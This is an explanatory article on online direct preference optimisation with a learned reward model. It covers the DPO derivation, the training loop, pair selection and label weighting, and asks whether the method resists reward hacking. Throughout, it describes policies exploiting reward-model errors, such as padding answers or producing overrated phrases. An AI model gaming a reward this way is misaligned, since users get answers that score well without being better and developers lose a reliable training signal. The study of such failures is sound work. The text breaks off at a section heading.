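# Online direct preference optimisation with a learned reward model: how it works and how far it resists reward hacking

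## What is the method trying to do, and what is reward hacking?

Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a separate reward model ranks them, and a loss function shifts the language model towards the higher-ranked answer. Online DPO is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of techniques developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It shares the best-known weakness of RLHF, which is reward hacking. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so training can drive the language model towards answers that score well but that people do not prefer.

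### From demonstrations to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a basic recipe with three steps: teaching a language model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and then optimising the language model against that reward model.

The teaching step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers written by people and train the model to predict those answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

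A reward model learns from preference pairs. For each pair, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, someone asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer reply, which was also more up to date and more cautious. The label does not record which of these properties led to the choice, so the reward model has to infer it from many pairs and can infer it wrongly.

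To turn such labels into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and lets only the gap between scores matter:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that outputs a single number. They fit it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the result, and DPO depends on this property.

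### The objective and its solution

From here on the language model under training is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. KL divergence measures this drift as the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, and β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

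This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution that folds the reward into the reference model:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π\*, the reference model with each answer reweighted by exp(r/β).

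If the reward model scores one answer one point above another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first answer over the second by exp(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. It is the same when the extra point is an error by the reward model.

### The DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid it. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward:

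r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). Both answers reply to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human preference purely through the optimal policy and the reference model. Put the trainable policy π in place of π\*, ask which policy makes the observed preferences most likely, and the DPO loss for a pair follows:

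−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the earlier reward-model loss, except that it uses β log(π/π_ref) as the score. This score is called the implicit reward, and it is higher when the policy gives an answer a higher probability relative to the reference model.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by β · σ(implicit reward of loser − implicit reward of winner). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the sigmoid factor is one half. This factor shrinks towards zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and grows towards one when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate.

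The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs that people have already labelled, so it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The online variant with a learned reward model uses both. The policy generates new pairs of responses as it trains, and the reward model labels which response in each pair is better. The loss is the same, but it now trains the policy to fit the reward model's labels, including its errors.

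### What reinforcement learning does with the same score

The older route trains on the reward score itself. Three algorithms recur in the comparisons with online DPO.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compares an answer's reward with the reward predicted by a second trained network, the value function, and makes the answer's tokens more probable when the reward is higher than predicted. It also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, which removes the incentive for very large updates (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

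*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) to RLHF. RLOO samples k answers to a prompt and subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. The difference determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer. RLOO does not use a value function.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also scores a group of answers to one prompt, but it subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping, drops the value function, and puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

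### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score by exploiting its errors, without the improvement the score is meant to measure. Padding is the standard example. Suppose that longer answers in the preference data were usually better because they contained more information. The reward model then learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against it keeps rewarding extra words well past the length at which they stop helping the reader. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this case to explain how a reward model fails outside its training data. They also saw it in practice, in policies that produced very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

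Such exploitation appears in measurements as over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality levels off or drops. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The term "over-optimisation" is used a little loosely. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it strictly as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward, but they also refer to performance that only plateaus.

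### The gold-reward experiment

Seeing the pattern requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores during training.

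They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling involves no training at all: the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, and a simple curve described each. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for fitted coefficients, the gain in gold reward was

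best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes the drag that eventually reverses them. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the drag grows only with the logarithm of d, and the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning curve cannot hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

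Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation, and more preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to how much it over-optimised, although two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where features that used to signal quality no longer do, as with padding. Random noise in the reward model could make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would not be enough to make it fall. They show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, selecting on the proxy partly selects for noise, but the expected gold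 reward still rises with every increase in the proxy.

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty strengths and found that the penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL distance. Its effect was much like ending training early, since it made the policy stop at a shorter distance. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their hyperparameters. The penalty is still useful because limiting the distance prevents the damage that would occur if the policy moved further. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial because a policy that maximises reward without it loses coherence.

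KL distance was also a poor way to compare methods. PPO needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher gold peak. Comparing online DPO with reinforcement learning at equal KL has the same problem.

If developers split training into k rounds and fit a new reward model on fresh labels after each, the paper's fitted curve implies an extra gold reward of b · d · log k, under assumptions that the researchers had not tested. This result is easy to misapply to online DPO because the paper uses "online" to mean collecting new labels from the source of truth. Online DPO generates new answers, but the reward model that ranks them can stay frozen throughout, in which case nothing corrects its errors.

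The experiment is dated in one sense, since it used GPT-3 models and a single set of instruction-following prompts. Its design is still in use, with the same main limitation. It uses a gold model in place of people, so it doesn't measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want.

### How the problem looks in 2026

Liu and colleagues define reward hacking without reference to any particular training method. Let u(x, y) be the true, unobserved usefulness of an answer and r̂(x, y) the learned reward. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves the policy to answers with high r̂ and no correspondingly high u. What counts is therefore the error r̂ − u at the answers that optimisation selects, and the average error can be a poor guide to it. A reward model that scores 999 candidate answers correctly and wildly overrates one more has a small average error, and a search for the highest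 score will end on precisely that one. (The survey's own formula has the sign of the error reversed, apparently by a slip; the argument needs it this way round.)

As training changes the policy, its distribution of answers shifts away from the one the reward model learned from and includes answers that were rare or absent in the preference data. Good accuracy on held-out pairs therefore does not show that a reward model is safe to optimise against.

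Aouad and colleagues studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They reran the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve, and it predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by about 40%.

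The measured peaks in gold reward fit that shape closely. But plain log M fits about as well for the smallest proxies, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for very slow growth in general. The experiment didn't train a policy. It used best-of-n and a direct approximation of π\*, made by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers according to exp(r̂/β). It therefore gives evidence about how good the target π\* is for a given reward model, but not about whether online DPO and PPO do more or less damage as they train towards it.

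### The claim under test

The claim is that online DPO exploits the errors of a learned reward model less than the alternatives do. It contains two separate comparisons.

Online DPO can be compared with DPO on a fixed dataset, which can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. Both use the same loss, but online DPO trains on the policy's own fresh answers, ranked by a reward model, while the fixed dataset contains pairs that someone collected in advance. Online DPO can also be compared with reinforcement learning (PPO, RLOO or GRPO) on the same reward model. In that case both methods train on fresh answers with the same scorer, and only the update differs. Evidence for one comparison does not carry over to the other, because any benefit online DPO gets from fresh data does not set it apart from PPO, which also trains on fresh answers.

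In either case, we have to use the gold reward to judge whether the method resists reward hacking. A lower score from the learned reward model does not by itself show that the method protects against hacking, because a policy that has barely changed from its starting point will also have hacked very little.

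## How does one training step work?

A step of online DPO begins with a batch of prompts and ends with one small change to the policy's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual form: sample K answers per prompt from the current policy, score them all, pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, apply the DPO loss, and start again with new answers. In pseudocode:

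```
given: a set of prompts
       policy π, starting from the supervised fine-tuned model
       reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the same model
       frozen reward model r
       settings β, K and temperature T

repeat:
    draw a batch of prompts
    for each prompt x:
        sample answers y_1 ... y_K from π at temperature T
        compute the scores r(x, y_1) ... r(x, y_K)
        y_w = answer with the highest score
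        y_l = answer with the lowest score
        if y_w and y_l are the same text, skip this prompt
        Δ = [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)]
            − [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]
        loss = −log σ(β·Δ)
    average the losses over the batch
    take one gradient step on π, treating answers and labels as fixed
```

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Computing it takes one pass through the model over the finished text, which is far less work than generating the text token by token.

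The last line of the pseudocode simplifies the gradient. The policy's weights affect the loss in two ways, because they determine which answers are sampled and how probable those answers are. An exact gradient would account for both effects, but *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accounts only for the second, by placing a stop-gradient on the sampling and labelling. Each update is then an ordinary DPO update on a very small dataset that the policy has just generated. This keeps the computation simple but weakens the link between the update and the reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that no theorem establishes how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

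### How strongly each pair pushes

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

The factor β · σ(−βΔ) is the pair's weight. Guo and colleagues used β = 0.1, as did *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose the policy writes answer A, with log-probability −120, and answer B, with log-probability −135, and the reward model prefers A. At the first step, the policy still equals the reference model, so Δ = 0. A being much more likely than B doesn't affect Δ, which measures only movement away from the reference model. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, and the weight is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

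Suppose that later in training the policy gives A a log-probability of −108 and B one of −143. (Sampling rarely produces the same long text twice, but the arithmetic holds for any pair.) The winner has gained 12 and the loser has lost 8, so Δ = 20 and βΔ = 2. The loss has fallen to 0.13. The weight is now 0.1 × 0.119, or about 0.012, which is roughly a quarter of what it was.

If the reward model had preferred B at that point, Δ would be −20 and the weight 0.088. A label that contradicts the policy's current ranking therefore gets about seven times the weight of one that agrees with it, whether the label is right or wrong.

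A Δ of 20 means that the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of almost 500 million, but in a long answer the change per token is modest. If A has 200 tokens, a gain of 12 in its log-probability makes each token about 6% more likely on average.

The reward scores determine only which answer wins. They don't appear in the formula, so the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the update.

### Which answers to compare

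Guo and colleagues sample two answers per prompt, and so does *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small open models from the French company Mistral. *WildReward* (2026), which uses online DPO to test a reward model, samples eight and pairs the best with the worst, and so do Dong and colleagues.

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest widens the gap between winner and loser. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, two random answers differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of eight differ by about 2.8. A wide gap makes it less likely that slight noise in the reward model decided the winner. But the selection also tends to pick winners that the reward model overrates and losers that it underrates. This is the selection effect of best-of-n sampling, applied at every step. The effect is mild for a single step. Dong and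 colleagues quote an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy it samples from, which is about 1.2 for n = 8. The policy then moves towards the selected answers, and the next selection starts from the updated policy.

Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers discards six of the eight. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use the rest in mathematics training, where a program checks answers instead of a reward model. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and averaged the losses, but this performed about the same as using one random pair.

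Choosing pairs more carefully doesn't seem to help much either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared random pairs with a two-stage selection that first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The selection brought no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When this model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, with a safety reward model as the labeller, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average and varied greatly between runs. With selected pairs, its accuracy stayed level. Neither experiment compares random pairs with best-against-worst pairs under a learned reward model, so the effect of that choice on reward hacking is still inferred from the statistics.

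Sampling temperature also controls how different the answers are. The sampler divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. *Ministral 3* reports 0.7, Guo and colleagues 0.9, and Lanchantin and colleagues 1.0. Dong and colleagues draw half of their answers at 1.0 and half at 0.7 for variety. At a low temperature the two answers may be nearly the same, and the label then depends on trivial differences. A high temperature produces more unusual text, some of it unlike anything in the reward model's training data. At any temperature other than 1, the answers don't come exactly from the distribution π in the formulas, so even fully online training is slightly off-policy.

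### How the reward model labels a pair

The pseudocode uses a scalar reward model, which scores one answer at a time. A pairwise reward model takes both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. Dong and colleagues built one of each from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For the pairwise version, they fine-tuned the model to reply "A" or "B" and calculated the preference probability by dividing the probability of "A" by the combined probability of the two letters. They shuffled the order of the answers in the training data because such models can become biased towards the answer in one position.

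On RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, the pairwise model beat the scalar model at reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%) and scored within about two points of it in the other categories. Dong and colleagues still trained their policy with the scalar model. Ranking eight answers takes eight scalar scores but up to 28 pairwise comparisons, and a developer can easily subtract a length penalty from a scalar score. A pairwise model's preferences can also be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), which is impossible when each answer has a single score.

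With only two answers per prompt, the difference in compute between pairwise and scalar reward models mostly disappears. *Ministral 3* uses a pairwise reward model. The online DPO trainer in TRL, an open-source library, can use either a pairwise judge, as in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, or a scalar reward model, as in an older copy of that documentation.

The next choice is how much of the reward model's output to keep. A hard label keeps only the winner, so a pair at 51% and a pair at 99% produce the same update. A soft label keeps the probability p that the first answer is preferred. *Ministral 3* takes this route, with a two-sided loss that weights each answer by its probability of being preferred. In its plain form such a loss is

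−p · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ)

where Δ is now the first answer's log-ratio minus the second's. The weight becomes β · (p − σ(βΔ)). It reaches zero when the policy's own preference probability, σ(βΔ), equals p, and beyond that point it changes sign. The table compares a hard label with a soft label of p = 0.73, the probability that corresponds to a one-point reward gap, again for β = 0.1.

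| Δ | Weight with a hard label | Weight with a soft label, p = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.012 | −0.015 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −0.026 |

With the hard label, the push weakens as Δ grows but never stops. The soft label stops it at Δ = 10 and reverses it beyond that point. This limit is only as reliable as the reward model's probabilities. If an overconfident model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a doubtful pair, the update is almost the same as with a hard label.

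### The reference model and the age of the answers

Dong and colleagues keep the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference model throughout. Δ therefore measures all the policy's movement since training began, and the weights shrink as the policy moves in the rewarded direction. The alternative is to replace the reference model now and then with a recent copy of the policy. Each replacement resets Δ to zero and returns the weight on a hard-labelled pair to 0.05.

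Refreshing the reference model loosens the tie to the original model. The best policy for a given reward is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). If training reached that optimum and the result became the new reference model, the next optimum would apply the same factor again. After m such rounds, the total factor would be exp(m·r/β), the same as dividing β by m. Real training doesn't converge between refreshes, so refreshing loosens the tie by less than this.

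Keeping the reference model fixed is not always safer. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics, a fixed reference model made it more likely that answers would collapse to very short lengths and performance would drop too.

The same researchers describe the age of the answers by s, the number of updates between successive copies of the policy into the answer generator. Fully online training has s = 1, offline training has s = ∞, and semi-online training lies between. A larger s lets the generator produce answers for many steps in parallel without waiting for the trainer. On open-ended instructions, with a learned reward model, s = 5 and s = 10 worked about as well as s = 1, but s = 100 was too unstable to use. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, which 32 steps covered, so the useful range of s may differ on larger datasets.

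Iterative DPO, the version in *RLHF Workflow*, collects new pairs much less often. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each, and trained on every pair collected so far, including those from older policies. The DPO loss can use old pairs without correction because it doesn't depend on where the answers came from. PPO needs probability ratios and clipping to handle even slightly stale answers.

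### What has to fit in memory

Dong and colleagues note that PPO keeps four language models loaded: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the reference model. Online DPO has no value function, so it needs three. DPO on a fixed dataset needs only the policy and the reference model.

Online DPO drops only one of PPO's four models, the value function, but this saves more than a quarter of the memory because PPO has to train that model as well as the policy. Training a model requires storing gradients and optimiser statistics as well as weights. In a common setup, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for a frozen model. If all the models have 8 billion parameters, PPO needs roughly 290 gigabytes and online DPO roughly 160, excluding the memory used to process text. Developers can reduce both figures by training only small add-on matrices, as Oh and colleagues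 did with LoRA.

Online DPO does not have this advantage over GRPO and RLOO, which also have no value function. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that in each update, online DPO computes gradients for only two answers per prompt, while GRPO computes them for a whole group. Both methods still have to generate the answers. In their experiments, 32 GPUs trained the model and another 8 only generated text.

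### Where the method came from

The present algorithm combines two lines of work. Its step-by-step loop comes from Guo and colleagues, who called it online AI feedback and designed it to fix two mismatches in ordinary DPO. The answers in a fixed dataset often come from a different model, and even if they don't, the policy moves away from them as it learns. Guo and colleagues instead had the policy write a fresh pair of answers at every step and asked a larger language model which was better. The larger model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel any position bias. Human raters preferred the trained policy's answers to those of offline DPO. The labels were also easy to steer. When the researchers told the judge to prefer shorter answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40.

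Guo and colleagues deliberately left out a trained reward model. They argued that a reward model learns from one set of answers and then has to label another, so the mismatch moves from the policy to the reward model. A prompted language-model judge avoids this mismatch because it isn't fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, but it makes errors of its own. They used a different language model for their automatic evaluation, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

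The use of a trained reward model comes from iterative DPO, which had used one to label the policy's answers since 2023. *Ministral 3* combines this approach with the online method, which it credits to Guo and colleagues, by using a trained pairwise reward model to rank the answers.

*Ministral 3* abbreviates online DPO as ODPO, but *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses the same abbreviation for a different method, which changes the loss and does not require fresh sampling. It minimises −log σ(βΔ − offset) instead of −log σ(βΔ), where the offset grows with the difference in quality between the two answers. When one answer is clearly better, βΔ must therefore be larger before the gradient becomes small. This makes the update depend on the size of the reward gap, which online DPO with hard labels ignores.

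### Why use a separate reward model?

A separate model ranks the policy's answers because a ranking by the policy's current implicit reward would add no new information. The winner would always be the answer whose probability had already risen more, so Δ would be positive for every pair and each update would widen an existing gap. At the first step there would be no differences to rank, and after that the updates would reinforce any accidental drift.

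A frozen copy of a policy already trained on human preferences would do better, because its implicit reward reflects those preferences. But the copy would then effectively be a separate reward model.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. The implicit reward does change with the policy, because it is computed from it, but it may still become inaccurate about what people prefer, and inaccurate labels are not useful. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) instead argues that lacking an explicit reward model limits DPO's ability to adapt as the policy changes, and uses an external reward model to label the policy's new answers.

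Dong and colleagues offer a more general reason, though they do not test it. They conjecture that a model trained to tell good answers from bad ones usually generalises better than one trained to write good ones. If so, a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons can still usefully label answers that the policy would handle badly if it were trained directly on those comparisons.

### One loss behind DPO and RLOO

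Online DPO and reinforcement learning look like different kinds of algorithm, one a classifier and the other a reward maximiser. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a paper from NVIDIA that also compares the methods experimentally, derive both from a single loss. It measures how far the policy's implicit reward gap is from a target gap set by the reward model:

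D[ βΔ ‖ η · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ]

D is some measure of distance and η is a scaling factor. Different choices of distance and target give different algorithms.

DPO-family methods measure the distance between the two gaps by converting each to a preference probability with σ and taking the KL divergence between the probabilities. If the target gap is infinite, the target probability is 1 and the loss reduces to −log σ(βΔ), which is DPO with hard labels. A finite target gap gives the loss for DPO with soft labels, up to a constant that does not affect the gradient. When p comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model, the target gap is the reward gap.

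RLOO can be derived from a squared-distance loss. For each of K fresh answers, the loss subtracts the average implicit reward of the other answers from the answer's own implicit reward, does the same with the reward model's scores, and squares the difference between the two results. It then sums these squares over all K answers. With η = 1, the gradient of this loss matches the RLOO gradient up to a constant factor, with the KL penalty included in the reward.

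For two answers, RLOO and online DPO both move the policy along the same direction, ∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x), but with different strengths. RLOO's strength is proportional to (r₁ − r₂) − βΔ, while hard-label DPO moves towards the winner with strength β · σ(−βΔ). If the policy still equals the reference model, increasing the reward gap between the answers from 1 point to 10 makes the RLOO update ten times as strong, while the weight in online DPO stays at 0.05.

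## Why might the updates resist reward hacking?

The most direct reason to expect online DPO to suffer less from a bad reward score is that, with hard labels, the size of the reward gap has no effect on the update. Four other features might also help. The update from a pair shrinks as its margin grows, the loss includes the reference model, the policy trains on its own current mistakes, and errors common to both answers cancel. But these arguments all concern how a reward model's error affects a single update, and an error that is harmless in one update can still add up over the thousands in a training run.

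### One wild score cannot dominate

In this example, two prompts each have two fresh answers. The reward model scores the first pair 1.0 and 1.2 and the second pair 1.0 and 9.0. The 9.0 is a mistake, given only because the answer contains a phrase that raises the score.

With hard labels and β = 0.1, both pairs start with a weight of 0.05. Two-sample RLOO instead multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, which is its score minus the other answer's. The advantages are ±0.2 in the first pair and ±8 in the second, so RLOO gives the faulty pair's gradients forty times as much weight.

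The difference matters most inside a batch. If 63 pairs are like the first and one is like the second, the faulty pair receives 39% of the total weight under RLOO and 1.6% under hard-label DPO. If the faulty score were 81 instead of 9, the pair's share would rise to 86% under RLOO but stay the same under DPO. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down any batch gradient above a set size, doesn't change these shares because it scales every pair's contribution by the same factor.

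This protection works best against errors that are large and rare, because an overrated answer still wins its comparison. If the policy learns to reliably produce a phrase that the reward model overrates, answers containing it will keep winning, and many small updates in the wrong direction can do as much damage as a few large ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the risk of reward hacking depends on how often a reward model makes extreme errors. If its errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are very improbable, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true usefulness. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so scores like the 9.0 may be less common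 than the argument for a cap assumes, though Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

There is also evidence that high scores are unreliable well short of such extremes. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the reward model's implied probability that the policy's answer beats one from the reference model with the verdicts of a language-model judge. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, but above that, a higher score was a poor guide to quality. If the reward model is least accurate at the top of its scale, ignoring the size of score differences there loses little information.

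However, a cap alone isn't enough. In the same paper, clipping PPO's rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean didn't stop reward hacking.

GRPO with two answers has the same cap as DPO. It subtracts the answers' mean score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. For scores of 1.0 and 1.2, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1; for 1.0 and 9.0, they are 5 and 4. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that GRPO with two samples keeps only the sign of the reward difference, which is the same information as a hard label. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, describe two-answer GRPO as an online form of DPO. In their experiments, it kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with sixteen answers, but the rewards were correct-or-incorrect results from an automatic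 checker, so the experiments did not test the effect of outliers in a learned score.

GRPO's cap on advantages is looser in larger groups. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) quotes the formula for rewards of 0 or 1, which is that if a share p of the answers succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). A lone success gets 2.6 among eight answers and 3.9 among sixteen, and no set of scores can produce a higher advantage in groups of those sizes. One extremely high score also inflates the standard deviation, which squeezes the other answers' advantages together. In a group of eight, the other seven would all have advantages close to −0.38, and the update would barely distinguish the good ones from the bad.

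### Near-ties get full weight too

Hard labels give a pair of responses scored 1.0 and 1.2 the same weight as a pair with a clear winner, even though the 0.2 gap may only be noise in the reward model.

If the noise is random, it mainly slows learning. Suppose one answer is really 0.2 points better and the noise in the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. The label is then wrong about 34% of the time. Over many similar pairs, the updates from wrong labels cancel about half of the updates from right ones, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but only about a third as fast as it would if every label were right.

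Hard labels shrink large errors in the reward and magnify small ones, so a small, consistent bias is more dangerous. If the reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers a bonus of 0.2 points, the longer one wins every time, and hard-label DPO moves the policy towards it at full weight. RLOO would use an advantage of only 0.2. Whether hard labels reduce reward hacking overall therefore depends on which kind of error the reward model makes.

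The length bias may have more influence as training continues. If the quality gap between two fresh answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the 0.2-point bonus makes the longer answer win 58% of the time. If training makes the policy more consistent and that standard deviation falls to 0.2, the longer answer wins 84% of the time. The reward model's bias stays the same, but the real differences in quality that could outweigh it become smaller.

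GRPO has the same weakness because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In image generation, reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the small spread turns trivial gaps into large advantages. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking in that setting to it.

Soft labels remove much of the excess weight that hard labels give to near-ties. For a reward gap of 0.2, the preference probability is σ(0.2) = 0.55, and for a gap of 8 it is σ(8) = 0.9997. At the start of training, the update weights are 0.005 and 0.05 respectively, so the near-tie counts for a tenth of what it did under hard labels. The weight is still capped, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

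Soft labels weaken the protection against outliers somewhat. In the batch of 64 pairs, the faulty pair's share of the weight rises from 1.6% to 14%, because the near-tied pairs get less weight. That is still well below the 39% under RLOO, and it would stay at 14% if the faulty score were 81.

Sun and colleagues extend the soft-label loss to more than two answers. They apply a softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, to the reward scores and again to the implicit rewards. Each answer's weight is the difference between its two shares, which lies between −1 and 1. When they trained on the gold reward, the experiment's true standard, the reward rose faster than with RLOO and the KL divergence grew more slowly. The RLOO run they plotted broke down partway. This is evidence that bounded weights make optimisation steadier, but it doesn't show that they protect against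 a reward model's errors, because the gold reward had none.

### The push fades, but new pairs keep arriving

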